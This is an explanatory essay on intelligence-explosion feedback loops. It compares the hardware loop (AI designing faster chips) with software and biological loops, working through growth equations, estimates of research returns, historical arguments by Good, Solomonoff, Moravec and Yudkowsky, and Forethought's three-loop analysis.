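# Intelligence explosion as a feedback loop: is AI designing faster computers the model case, or one technology among many that would do?

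## The question, and what makes a feedback loop explosive

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in the ability of minds or machines, caused by a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes one of its inputs. The usual example is AI that designs faster computers, which run faster AI, which designs still faster computers. Some writers think the loop that matters is in software instead. Others think any set of technologies that improve one another could produce an explosion, including technologies that improve people.

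The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

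Good wrote of designing "machines", without specifying hardware or software. He offered no blueprint and promised "no reference to transistors, diodes, and cryogenics". He did guess that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain a vast artificial neural network, perhaps connected by tiny radio transmitters, and he thought people might conceivably build small early versions out of DNA. He would not speculate about the machines that would follow the first one: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Fourteen years earlier, in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, Good (1951) had focused on software, and thought a machine would probably go from inferior to superior to a man if it "could do its own programming". His argument fits a hardware loop and a software loop equally well, so it does not settle which is the model case.

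In the narrower textbook picture, as the philosopher David Chalmers describes it, human-level AI designs faster processors, the AI designers run faster on them, and the design cycle keeps getting shorter. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a speed explosion and treats it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since the AI only has to get faster, not smarter.

The rival example is biological. Computers speed up genetic research, the research leads to abler people, and those people build better computers and do better genetics. Good came close to this example in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought it more likely that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but if it had one, the main hope of explosive progress would lie with "specially bred men and women", and the ceiling might last only until those people worked on the problem.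 He did not include the help that computers would give to the breeding, and without that step the loop does not close. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the philosopher David Pearce makes computers less central. He describes humans as "organic robots" who will rewrite their own genetic source code and so improve themselves recursively.

### Boosts and loops

Suppose a new tool makes every chip engineer twice as productive. Chips improve faster for a while, but if the better chips don't help the engineers, the gain comes only once. In a feedback loop, the product improves its makers, who then make a better product, which improves them again.

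Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) remark in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that arguably most technologies have feedback loops of this sort. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the example of computer chips, which power better tools for designing chips. In their view, AI may differ from other technologies in how much of the work the product does. Chip design tools help engineers, whereas AI could take over the engineers' tasks one after another, so that each advance speeds up a larger share of the research than the last.

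Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a machine able to do all of AI research would still produce no explosion if new ideas became harder to find quickly enough, or if research ran short of something the machine could not supply. They use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for AI progress that speeds up with no growth in human labour, computing power or any other outside input. They roughly estimate that AI already has a feedback loop but has not reached that point. For acceleration to sustain itself, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, though it seems to be rising.

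### The growth equation

Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for the progress of a technology. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adapts it to AI step by step. Let A be the level of the technology and L the number of researchers working on it:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which the technology improves, and δ (delta) is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) reflects the loss from many researchers working at once. They duplicate one another's work and need coordinating, so doubling their number less than doubles what they get done, and Ord takes λ to be at most 1. The exponent β (beta) reflects diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so further progress gets harder, and it does so more quickly when β is larger.

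Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ · L^λ · A^(−β). With a fixed staff of human researchers, this rate falls as A rises. A tool that doubles every researcher's output gives a one-off boost, multiplying the growth rate by 2^λ at first. But ideas get harder to find as the technology advances, and the growth rate is back where it started once A has grown by a factor of 2^(λ/β). If λ and β both equal 1, the boost wears off after one doubling of the technology.

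Now let AI do the research. Take A to be the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of computing power, and call the computing power C. The effective number of researchers is then C times A. The research organisation Epoch AI describes the mechanism in words: better algorithms let developers run more AI researchers on the same computers, and those researchers find better algorithms still. With CA in place of L, the equation becomes

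dA/dt = δ · (CA)^λ · A^(1−β)

and the growth rate becomes δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β).

Doubling A now has two opposite effects. It doubles the research staff, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it uses up easy ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Each doubling therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. Chan and colleagues express the same condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, with the threshold at r = 1. Extra computing power raises the growth rate at every level of A but does not move the threshold.

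Some numbers help. Set λ at 1, keep computing power constant, and suppose that the first doubling of A takes twelve months. Everything then depends on β:

| β | r | Months taken by each successive doubling of A | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48, … | slower than exponential |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, … | exponential |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3, … | hyperbolic |

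Five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, take a little over eleven years when r is 0.67, five years when r is 1, and less than three years when r is 2. Progress never stops in any of these cases, so a loop below the threshold can still change a great deal, although each doubling takes longer than the last.

When r is 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months. In hyperbolic growth like this, the growth rate rises fast enough for the equation to reach infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. A hyperbola can still describe part of the growth well, possibly over many orders of magnitude, before some limit takes over. Chan and colleagues likewise note that r must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits.

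The ratio r can also be read as the number of times a technology's performance doubles when the total research put into it doubles. If research effort doubles every four years and performance doubles every two, r is 2. Epoch AI explains that people can use the conventional model to judge a future loop from past growth rates. On that model, if algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown, the returns look strong enough for an explosion once AI does the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains why the threshold is 1. When r is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles the supply of automated researchers, which "more than pays for the next doubling". When r is below 1, each round of progress adds less research effort than the next round needs.

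Throughout, r means this ratio, λ/β. Ord's paper uses the same letter for 1 + λ − β, the exponent on A in the combined equation. The ratio and the exponent cross 1 at the same point, when λ equals β, but they usually differ elsewhere. In the bottom row of the table, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5.

The equation has a weakness that matters for any comparison with genetics. A measures efficiency, so a higher A means more researchers but never cleverer ones. Ord observes that this makes it a model of a "labour explosion", not strictly of an intelligence explosion, and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Tadepalli objects that the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, which is hard to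 believe. Tadepalli's own model therefore requires both efficiency and capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. In the genetic example, the gain would come more from better researchers than from additional ones. Putting it through the standard equation therefore requires deciding how many ordinary researchers an exceptional one is worth, and Tadepalli's objection is that for some kinds of work no number of ordinary researchers would be enough.

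### What "substitutable" could mean

The claim that faster computers are substitutable (that another technology could take their place in the loop) could mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that other technologies can form the same kind of loop. This requires only a product that improves its own makers, directly or through other technologies. If Cunningham and colleagues are right that most technologies already have feedback loops, the claim is easy to accept, but for the same reason it doesn't establish much.

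A stronger claim is that those loops can be as powerful, meaning that r can exceed 1 for them too. A loop can have the right shape without meeting this condition. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort, so better technology has not been enough to keep up the pace. If computers improve genetics and genetics improves computers, neither field's r alone measures the strength of the loop between them, so *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models networks of technologies.

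The remaining claim is that the loops can be as fast. Speed is separate from strength, because r determines whether each doubling is shorter than the one before but does not determine how long the first one takes. Human population growth, for example, was a strong loop that started slowly. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives a population of about 200 million in the year 0, which took 1,100 years to double. The following doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people meant more farmers, but also more people thinking of better ways to farm, so on average a doubling of population more than doubled output. The loop therefore had r above 1, without computers for most of its history, but its five doublings took two thousand years. If the first doubling in the table took 25 years, roughly a human generation, instead of 12 months, the first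 three doublings in the r = 2 row would take 25, 18 and 12.5 years, and the row's 41 months would become about 85 years.

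## The case for faster computers as the model case

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, briefly set out the argument for a speed explosion in a 1996 essay, *Staring at the Singularity*, which Chalmers quotes. The argument starts from the premise that "computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." A subjective year is a year as the researcher experiences it. For a human researcher this is a calendar year, but for an AI researcher running on the chips it helps to design, it takes less calendar time whenever the chips get faster.

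Suppose that AI reaches the level of human chip engineers and takes over their work. After two years it has doubled the speed of computers, and therefore its own speed. It now gets through two subjective years of work in one calendar year, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so infinitely many fit into four years. After ten doublings, the AI runs 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and about a day and a half remains.

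The series holds the AI's speed fixed until each doubling is complete. If better chips came into use continuously, the AI would also speed up during the first two years. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, wrote this version as a differential equation. Let y be the subjective years of research done so far. With a doubling every two subjective years, speed is 2^(y/2), and since speed is also the rate at which subjective time passes,

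dy/dt = 2^(y/2)

The first doubling now takes 1.4 years and the second 0.7. Each doubling still takes half as long as the one before, so the whole series takes 2.9 years instead of 4.

The premise rests on the strong assumption that a fixed staff, working at a fixed speed, could go on doubling the speed of computers every two years forever. This means setting β, the growth equation's exponent for diminishing returns, to zero. The economist Robin Hanson (1996) objected within days on the Extropians mailing list, where Yudkowsky had also posted the argument. Hanson replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky would need "a bit more detailed argument" to show that it doubles every two subjective years. The second point is a question about the history of chip research, and economists have since measured much of what is needed to answer it.

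### Solomonoff's equations

The argument was already eleven years old. Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, had worked it out in more detail, and with money in it. Where Yudkowsky's researchers get faster, those of Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, become more numerous, because cheaper computing buys more of them. (Ord credits Solomonoff with the series 2 + 1 + ½, but the 1985 essay starts from doublings that take four years.)

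Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, with the human community as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on AI computers. Solomonoff's two equations are

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the first equation, the community grows by the money spent times what each dollar buys. In the second, computing power per dollar improves at a rate proportional to the size of the community. The constant A in this equation is unrelated to the A that stands for the level of technology in the growth equation. Solomonoff assumed that computing power per dollar normally doubles every four years when only people do the research (c = 1), which makes A = (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733.

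To combine the equations, rewrite the second as dx/dt = A·c·x and divide the first by it. The x cancels, leaving dc/dx = R/(A·c), or c·dc = (R/A)·dx. Integrating from the starting point, where c and x are both 1, gives (c² − 1)/2 = (R/A)(x − 1). Solving for R·x, which is the same thing as dc/dt, gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the squared term means that doubling the community quadruples the speed at which it grows, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. For any positive R, c reaches infinity at a finite date. Solomonoff gave the waiting time as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01 (integrating the equation directly gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years). When R is 1, a year's spending at the initial prices buys machines equal to the whole human community. Cutting that budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as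 long, because the human researchers go on making computers cheaper in the meantime.

Solomonoff guessed in 1985 that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 million. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the community of computer scientists, would therefore cost $100 billion. If computing power per dollar doubled every four years, that price would fall to about $100 million after forty years. A budget of $10 million a year would then correspond to R = 0.1 and an explosion about eleven years later. Most of the growth in the model comes at the end. The community takes more than five years to double and nine years to grow sixfold, and it passes a factor of 100 about six weeks before becoming infinite.

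He did not believe that growth would actually become infinite. He wrote that infinities of this kind usually show that the equations stop being valid as one approaches them, and he thought the assumption most likely to fail was that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially. Its cost had fallen that way only because transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced transistors. For technologies not yet discovered, he admitted, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He still thought growth by a factor of at least 100 very likely within the eleven years.

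In Solomonoff's account, the fullest early statement of the hardware loop, the loop starts only once a machine can solve problems about as well as a person. He thought the "most critical bottleneck" to building such a machine was the lack of a general theory of problem solving, which might be anywhere from 1 to 50 years away. The start of the hardware loop therefore depends on a discovery about software.

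### Moravec's weaker condition

The roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the weakest assumption that would make the argument work, to see whether computers must keep doubling in speed. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers. He first assumed that each added unit of knowledge multiplies speed by a constant factor, so that V = exp(W). If only people add knowledge, and do so at a steady rate, speed follows the familiar exponential trend. If computers also contribute in proportion to their speed, dW/dt = 1 + V, and speed goes to infinity at a finite date.

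The second curve looks like the first for most of its length. In Moravec's units, computers contribute 0.16 times as much as people two time units before the curve reaches infinity, and 0.58 times as much one unit before. If human effort alone doubled computer speed every two years, a unit would be about 2.9 years, so machines would still be doing less than half of the work three years before that point.

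Moravec thought exp(W) "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and speed, and was surprised that the infinity disappeared only when speed was simply proportional to knowledge (V = W), which gives exponential growth. V = W² still produced an infinity. He had a reason to consider the square, since total computing power grows as the square of knowledge if both the power of each computer and the number of computers grow in proportion to knowledge.

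Whether the total design time is finite depends on how quickly the machines' speed grows. Suppose each generation does two subjective years of design work. If the nth generation runs n times as fast as the first, the calendar times are 2, 1, ⅔, ½ years and so on. Their sum grows without limit, but so slowly that the thousandth generation is finished after about fifteen years. If the nth generation runs n² times as fast, the times are 2, ½, 2/9, ⅛ years and so on, and all the generations together take about 3.3 years.

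In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec narrowed the gap further by letting total computing power, x, grow at the rate x^((n+1)/n). Starting from 1, the solution is (n/(n−t))^n, which reaches infinity at t = n. A large n brings the exponent close to 1 and pushes that date far into the future, but the date remains finite. With an exponent of 1.1, x reaches infinity at t = 10. Halfway there, at t = 5, it has grown 1,024-fold, against 148-fold for the ordinary exponential. Only a narrow class of functions, such as x(1 + log x), gives faster-than-exponential growth without reaching infinity in finite time.

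Moravec's result concerns the shape of the link between knowledge and speed, not whether knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power. Hal Finney (1999), a programmer on the Extropians list, doubted that it does. He thought that returns would diminish, and that a growing number of computers and people would waste more and more effort on coordination. Another member answered that such exercises "in effect try to reinvent fifty years of economic research". In the economists' equation, β represents the diminishing returns and λ represents the wasted effort.

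### Why hardware became the textbook case

Hardware is an attractive model case partly because people can measure it in operations per second and operations per dollar. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and Chalmers has to assume that it can be compared between systems before he can argue for an intelligence explosion.

Hardware also had a long and very regular record of improvement. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a trend known as Moore's law that is easy to extrapolate. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had a chart that showed a $1,000 computer matching a human brain and later reaching a billion times that power, all on the same trend. Around 2001, Yudkowsky asked him why the trend should stay the same once such machines were designing the chips. Kurzweil suggested that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the designers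 got better. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, replied that this would be a strange coincidence. Human engineers running at constant speed had already made exponential progress, so for faster engineers to do no better, the difficulty of improving chips would have to rise sharply just as AI took over. As an extreme case, he noted that designers who think a million times as fast as people would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and that it would be surprising if they still needed eighteen months for the next generation of chips.

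The third attraction is that faster computers directly speed up a worker who runs on them. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky distinguished engineers who use computers from engineers who run on them. Some people argued that Moore's law was already a feedback loop because chip designers used computers. Yudkowsky proposed testing this by asking how much the rate of progress would change if the designers had different computers. He guessed that a generation of chips would take nineteen months instead of eighteen if Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old machines, and seventeen if they received sealed machines from ten years in the future. If the engineers were instead uploads, human minds running as software on the chips they make, chips six doublings ahead would make everything they do 64 times as fast.

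A reader objected that the first guess was badly wrong, because nobody could simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old machines, and that the extra cost would still be small next to the rest of its budget. Neither had figures from inside Intel. The distinction is still valid, because better tools can speed up only the part of the work that is limited by the tools.

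Doubling one researcher's speed also avoids the duplication and coordination, represented by λ, that come with adding a second researcher. When discoveries have to come one after another, as some do, faster researchers get through them sooner, but adding researchers may not help. Yudkowsky observes that Intel had not doubled its research staff to bring out new chips twice as fast, and infers that it expected its best future ideas to depend on ideas it had yet to find.

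### Faster and smarter

Hanson's first point, that computer power is not smartness, matches Chalmers's distinction between a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion. Chalmers adds that the two could occur together. If every two subjective years of work produced a machine twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years. This would happen only because the speed keeps doubling. At constant speed, a 10% gain in intelligence every two years would be ordinary exponential growth.

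In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky wrote that a chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a person's, but a chimpanzee cannot do in four years what a person does in one. He thought that considering only faster researchers avoids "the really difficult and interesting part of the problem", which is what happens when the researchers get smarter.

Chess shows that skill need not rise in proportion to computing speed. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, plotted the ratings of the best chess computers over more than thirty years. The ratings rose almost linearly, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms grew exponentially. A lead of 100 points on the rating scale means an expected score of 64%, so each equal step in skill required a multiple of the computing power needed for the previous one.

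This objection is less damaging to the hardware loop than it seems. The loop needs AI that designs chips about as well as today's engineers but faster, even if it never becomes a better designer. A thousand years of competent engineering every calendar year would transform the chip industry even if none of the engineers was a genius. Solomonoff went further in an afterword to his essay. He thought a machine with n times the computing power would do much more than n times the science, because the parts of one large mind share everything instantly while human scientists have to talk. That remains a conjecture, and it contradicts the usual assumption that λ is at most 1.

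The stronger form of the complaint is that faster computers may explain what happens after AI takes over chip design, but they don't explain how the loop starts. If nobody knows how to build an AI that can do a chip engineer's job, faster chips do not provide one. Chalmers judged in 2010 that software was the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI, and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide to when AI would arrive.

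### Factories, experiments and Yudkowsky's change of mind

A chip design has no effect until a factory makes the chip. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the research group Forethought defines the chip technology loop as AI doing the thinking work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Even with no new factories, fitting a new technology into existing ones and printing a stock of chips takes many months. If every doubling in the series needed a fixed six months in the factory on top of the design time, twenty doublings would take about fourteen years instead of four, and infinitely many could no longer happen in a finite time.

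*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* considers the wider objection that thinking may soon have to wait for the physical world. Particle physicists wait for accelerators and astronomers for telescope time, and doubling the speed of astronomers would only make them "twice as frustrated". Yudkowsky replied that most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that the researchers' time, not the equipment, limits progress. If equipment did become the limit, he argued, people would invest in improving it. He conceded that even then the feedback loop could depend on a slow process, since people build new instruments far more slowly than a computer runs a new program.

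By then Yudkowsky had abandoned the argument he made at seventeen and no longer thought Moore's law would matter much in an intelligence explosion. He expected larger gains from better algorithms, and he expected an AI that wanted more computing power to spread onto existing machines before waiting for a factory to make new ones. He thought an AI would turn to chip factories only if every other route stalled before it could predict how proteins fold or find another way around large factories. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has since predicted the structures of most known proteins, and the industry still makes its chips in large factories, though Yudkowsky was imagining a far more capable AI.

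None of this makes the arithmetic in his series wrong. His objection is that the hardware loop may work, but a quicker loop would cause an intelligence explosion first. If the software loop turned out to be weak, his objection would fail and hardware would matter again.

He also mentioned that the speed at which a processor carries out one step after another had stopped doubling around 2004. This makes "speed explosion" a less accurate term, because chips have since improved mainly by doing more things at once. An AI that already uses many processors side by side may be able to turn some of that improvement into faster thought, but much of it will go toward running more workers. Adding workers brings back the duplication and coordination that faster workers would have avoided, so Solomonoff's model, with its growing community of machines, describes modern hardware better than Yudkowsky's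 series does.

### How much research Moore's law took

Hanson's second question, whether computer power would really double every two subjective years, depends on how much research each doubling needs. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measured output by the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled every two years, a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. For input, they collected the research spending of thirty semiconductor firms and eleven makers of semiconductor equipment worldwide. Because firms such as IBM do many kinds of research, the economists used patents to estimate how much of the spending went into semiconductors. They then divided that spending by the yearly income of university-educated workers to get the number of researchers it could have hired.

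The working-paper version of the study covers 1971 to 2014, when this research effort grew 18-fold. Transistor counts grew at about the same rate as before, so each researcher in 2014 contributed one eighteenth as much to the growth rate as a researcher in 1971 had. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. Yudkowsky's 1996 premise is therefore false, because a fixed staff could not have kept up the doublings.

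The result holds whether research is counted narrowly or broadly. Bloom and colleagues found that effort grew 8-fold when they included only the research most closely tied to chips, and 26-fold under a broad definition. Counting Intel alone gives a factor of 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company.

The same numbers give the returns, r. For the growth rate of transistor counts to stay constant, as it roughly did, the gain from more researchers must exactly offset the loss from harder ideas. That requires λ times the growth rate of L to equal β times the growth rate of A. Rearranged,

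r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of L = 35 ÷ 6.8 ≈ 5

Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in 43 years, while research effort doubled a little over four times. This estimate of r does not depend on λ. It is about 7 with the narrow count of research, about 4.6 with the broad one, and 2.6 even with Intel's figures, all well above the threshold of 1.

Transistors per chip are still not performance per dollar, which is what an AI developer buys. *Trends in GPU price performance* covers 470 graphics processors, the type of chip that runs most AI, released between 2006 and 2021. Calculations per second per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, and every 2.07 years for the models that AI researchers typically used. Set against research growth of 6.8% a year, those rates give an r of about 4 and 5. The periods do not match, so this is only a rough conversion, but it lands close to the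 figure that Forethought uses: about five doublings of performance per dollar for each doubling of hardware research. (Davidson and colleagues put hardware returns of this kind into their model of several linked technologies.)

With λ at 1, an r of 5 gives a β of 0.2, so each doubling in the four-year series takes 57% as long as the last instead of 50%. The times become 2, 1.15, 0.66 and 0.38 years and so on, and the total rises from 4 years to 4.7. Ideas about chips have become much harder to find, so each doubling needs more research, but in the model this delays the explosion by only eight months and falls far short of stopping the loop.

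There are better reasons to doubt that r is 5. The research budgets in the study paid for laboratories, machines and materials as well as thinking, and the calculation assumes that AI multiplies all of these. Suppose thinking accounts for half of the contribution to research, so that doubling it alone does as much as multiplying every input by √2. Then r falls to 2.5, and it would fall below 1 if thinking's share were less than a fifth. If the other inputs are bottlenecks, more thinking might soon achieve almost nothing, whatever its share was in the past.

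Bloom and colleagues point out that discoveries in other fields, such as materials science, may improve chips without appearing in the semiconductor budgets. This would make chip research look more productive than it is, so it doesn't weaken their finding that research productivity fell steeply. But it is another problem for estimating how strong the hardware loop is on its own, because it makes r too high.

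The past may also be a poor guide to the last stretch before physical limits. Forethought estimates that current chip technology could improve about a hundredfold and that better technology might reach a millionfold, near the least energy that ordinary computing can use for each operation. A millionfold is about twenty doublings, nearly as many as transistor counts went through between 1971 and 2014. That seems to leave a lot of room, but returns probably shrink as chips approach the limit. Taking all this into account, Forethought puts the chance that the chip technology loop would accelerate by itself at about 65%, provided that AI does all the thinking work and regulation does not slow it down. This is rather cautious, since the estimate begins with five doublings where one would be enough.

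### AI in chip design

AI already does some of the work in this loop. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie described a system, later named AlphaChip, that decides where the large blocks of memory and circuitry go on a chip. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those that took human experts months. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPUs, the company's own AI chips.

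Other chip researchers disputed the result. In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that it usually did worse than commercial software and an older technique that improves a layout by trying random changes. Google's researchers answered that the San Diego team had left out the stage in which the system trains on earlier chips, and had given it far less computing power. *Nature* investigated and in 2024 let Google's paper stand with an addendum. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a company, Ricursive Intelligence, to build AI that designs the chips on which later AI will run. Investors valued it at $4 billion in January 2026.

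Layout accounts for little of the improvement in new chips, whoever is right about the method. Google reports that AlphaChip placed 25 blocks of Trillium, the TPU it announced in 2024, with wires on average 6.2% shorter than in its human engineers' layouts. Trillium's peak computing power was 4.7 times that of the TPU v5e. Google attributed this gain to larger matrix-multiplication units and a higher clock speed, and gave no separate figure for AlphaChip. Shorter wires save some power and reduce delay, but a 6.2% reduction in length cannot explain much of a 4.7-fold gain.

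Nvidia's published figures also cover small parts of a chip. In 2022 the company reported that an AI system had designed adders, the circuits that add numbers, that were up to 25% smaller than equally fast ones from standard design software. Its Hopper processor, which has 80 billion transistors, contained nearly 13,000 copies of circuits designed by AI. Engineers chose the overall design, and the AI designed some of the circuits within it.

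By Yudkowsky's test, all of these are tools that engineers use, and taking them away would probably slow the next chip only slightly. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and repeatedly revise programs, has been applied to both hardware and software, so the results can be compared directly. In 2025 Google reported that the system had removed unnecessary bits from a circuit for multiplying matrices in a coming TPU. Google's standard design software independently found the same saving later in the process. AlphaEvolve had also found a better rule for assigning jobs to the computers in Google's data centres. When Google announced this, the rule had been in use for more than a year and, without any new chips, had recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide.

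## The case for software as the model case

Software is another candidate for the model case, besides faster processors. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought describes the "classic" scenario as a software loop in which AI finds better ways to build AI, and the improved AI then finds even better ones. Software here means algorithms, training data, methods of improving a model after its main training, and anything else that raises AI's performance without adding computing power.

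A new chip design must be manufactured before anyone can use it, but a developer can use a new training method on chips it already owns. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can put an improved model to work on research almost as soon as the model exists. If models run more efficiently, the company can also run more copies as researchers on the same chips, and more efficient training lets it produce a more capable model with those chips.

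The workforce would be large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while the leading AI companies employ thousands of human ones. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost about as much to run as today's models.

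### Forethought's three loops

Forethought describes a chip production loop in addition to the software and chip technology loops. In this loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running new factories, so the number of chips grows as well as their quality.

| Loop | Main delay in each turn | Odds that it accelerates alone | Room before physical limits |
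|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about three months | 50% | About 12 powers of ten |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and printing new chips: many months | 65% | About 6 powers of ten |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | 80% | About 5 powers of ten on Earth, 14 with all the sun's energy |

All three odds are rough and assume full automation, with no interference from regulation or conflict.

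Forethought expects AI companies to automate software research first, because the work is entirely digital and the companies can generate the data they need from their own workflows. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other companies, the tasks vary more, and checking a result can require a physical experiment. Chip production would come last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly. Even if AI took over software and chip research at the same time, software could drive most of the early progress, since it would go through several rounds of improvement before factories produced better chips.

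But Forethought thinks software is the least likely of the three to accelerate by itself, and chip production the most likely. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so output doubles when input does, and any improvement the robots make to their own technology pushes the returns above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower the returns, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. For chip technology, Forethought cuts the historical r of 5 to 3, assuming that thinking makes up 60% of the inputs. It then doubles that figure because better chips also allow developers to train better models, and settles on about 4 to allow for new ideas becoming harder to find. It puts r for software at around 1 or slightly higher. By these estimates the hardware loops are stronger, so the case for software depends on how soon its loop would start and how quickly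 it would run.

Software seems to have a lot of room to improve. Forethought estimates about 13 powers of ten of possible improvement in its paper's summary and about 12 in the body, a small difference given the uncertainty in either number. The lower estimate has two parts. Forethought supposes that developers will need about 10^29 calculations to train the first AI that matches the best humans. A person learns with about 10^24, so software could become 100,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. Forethought then guesses that another seven powers of ten are possible.

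Twelve powers of ten is about forty doublings. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software currently doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. At that pace, forty doublings would take fifteen years. Forethought expects the forty doublings together to produce about four jumps in ability, each as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### How strong the returns to software are

Researchers estimate r for software as they do for chips, by comparing past gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Forethought collects four such estimates by Epoch AI. The only one about training AI gives an r of about 1.4 for recognising images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The others are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a widely used method of optimisation) and 3.5 for problem-solving programs.

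All four measure only efficiency. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden raised the estimate to allow for software that lets AI do new things, and lowered it for other reasons, including limited computing power for experiments. Their estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The loop would be too weak to accelerate at the bottom of that range and nearly as strong as the chip technology loop at the top. Forethought's even odds are fair given such a wide range.

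Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI research and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Only one of the three 90% intervals lies wholly above 1. It starts at 1.07, while the other two start at 0.73 and 0.38.

Chan and colleagues average the central values to see what they would mean, and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

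A λ of 1.40 is odd, however, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles what they get done. Economists usually take λ to be at most 1. Keeping the same ratio but setting λ to 1 gives a β of 0.72. The explosion still happens, but more slowly. Each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and a tenfold acceleration takes twelve doublings, or about 23 months.

The ratio is also hard to estimate. Ho and Whitfill count researchers by the names on published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields who also contributed. If those fields grew at a different rate, the estimate of r is too high or too low. Existing estimates also use the efficiency of training, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of running a finished model, and nobody knows whether the returns are similar for the two.

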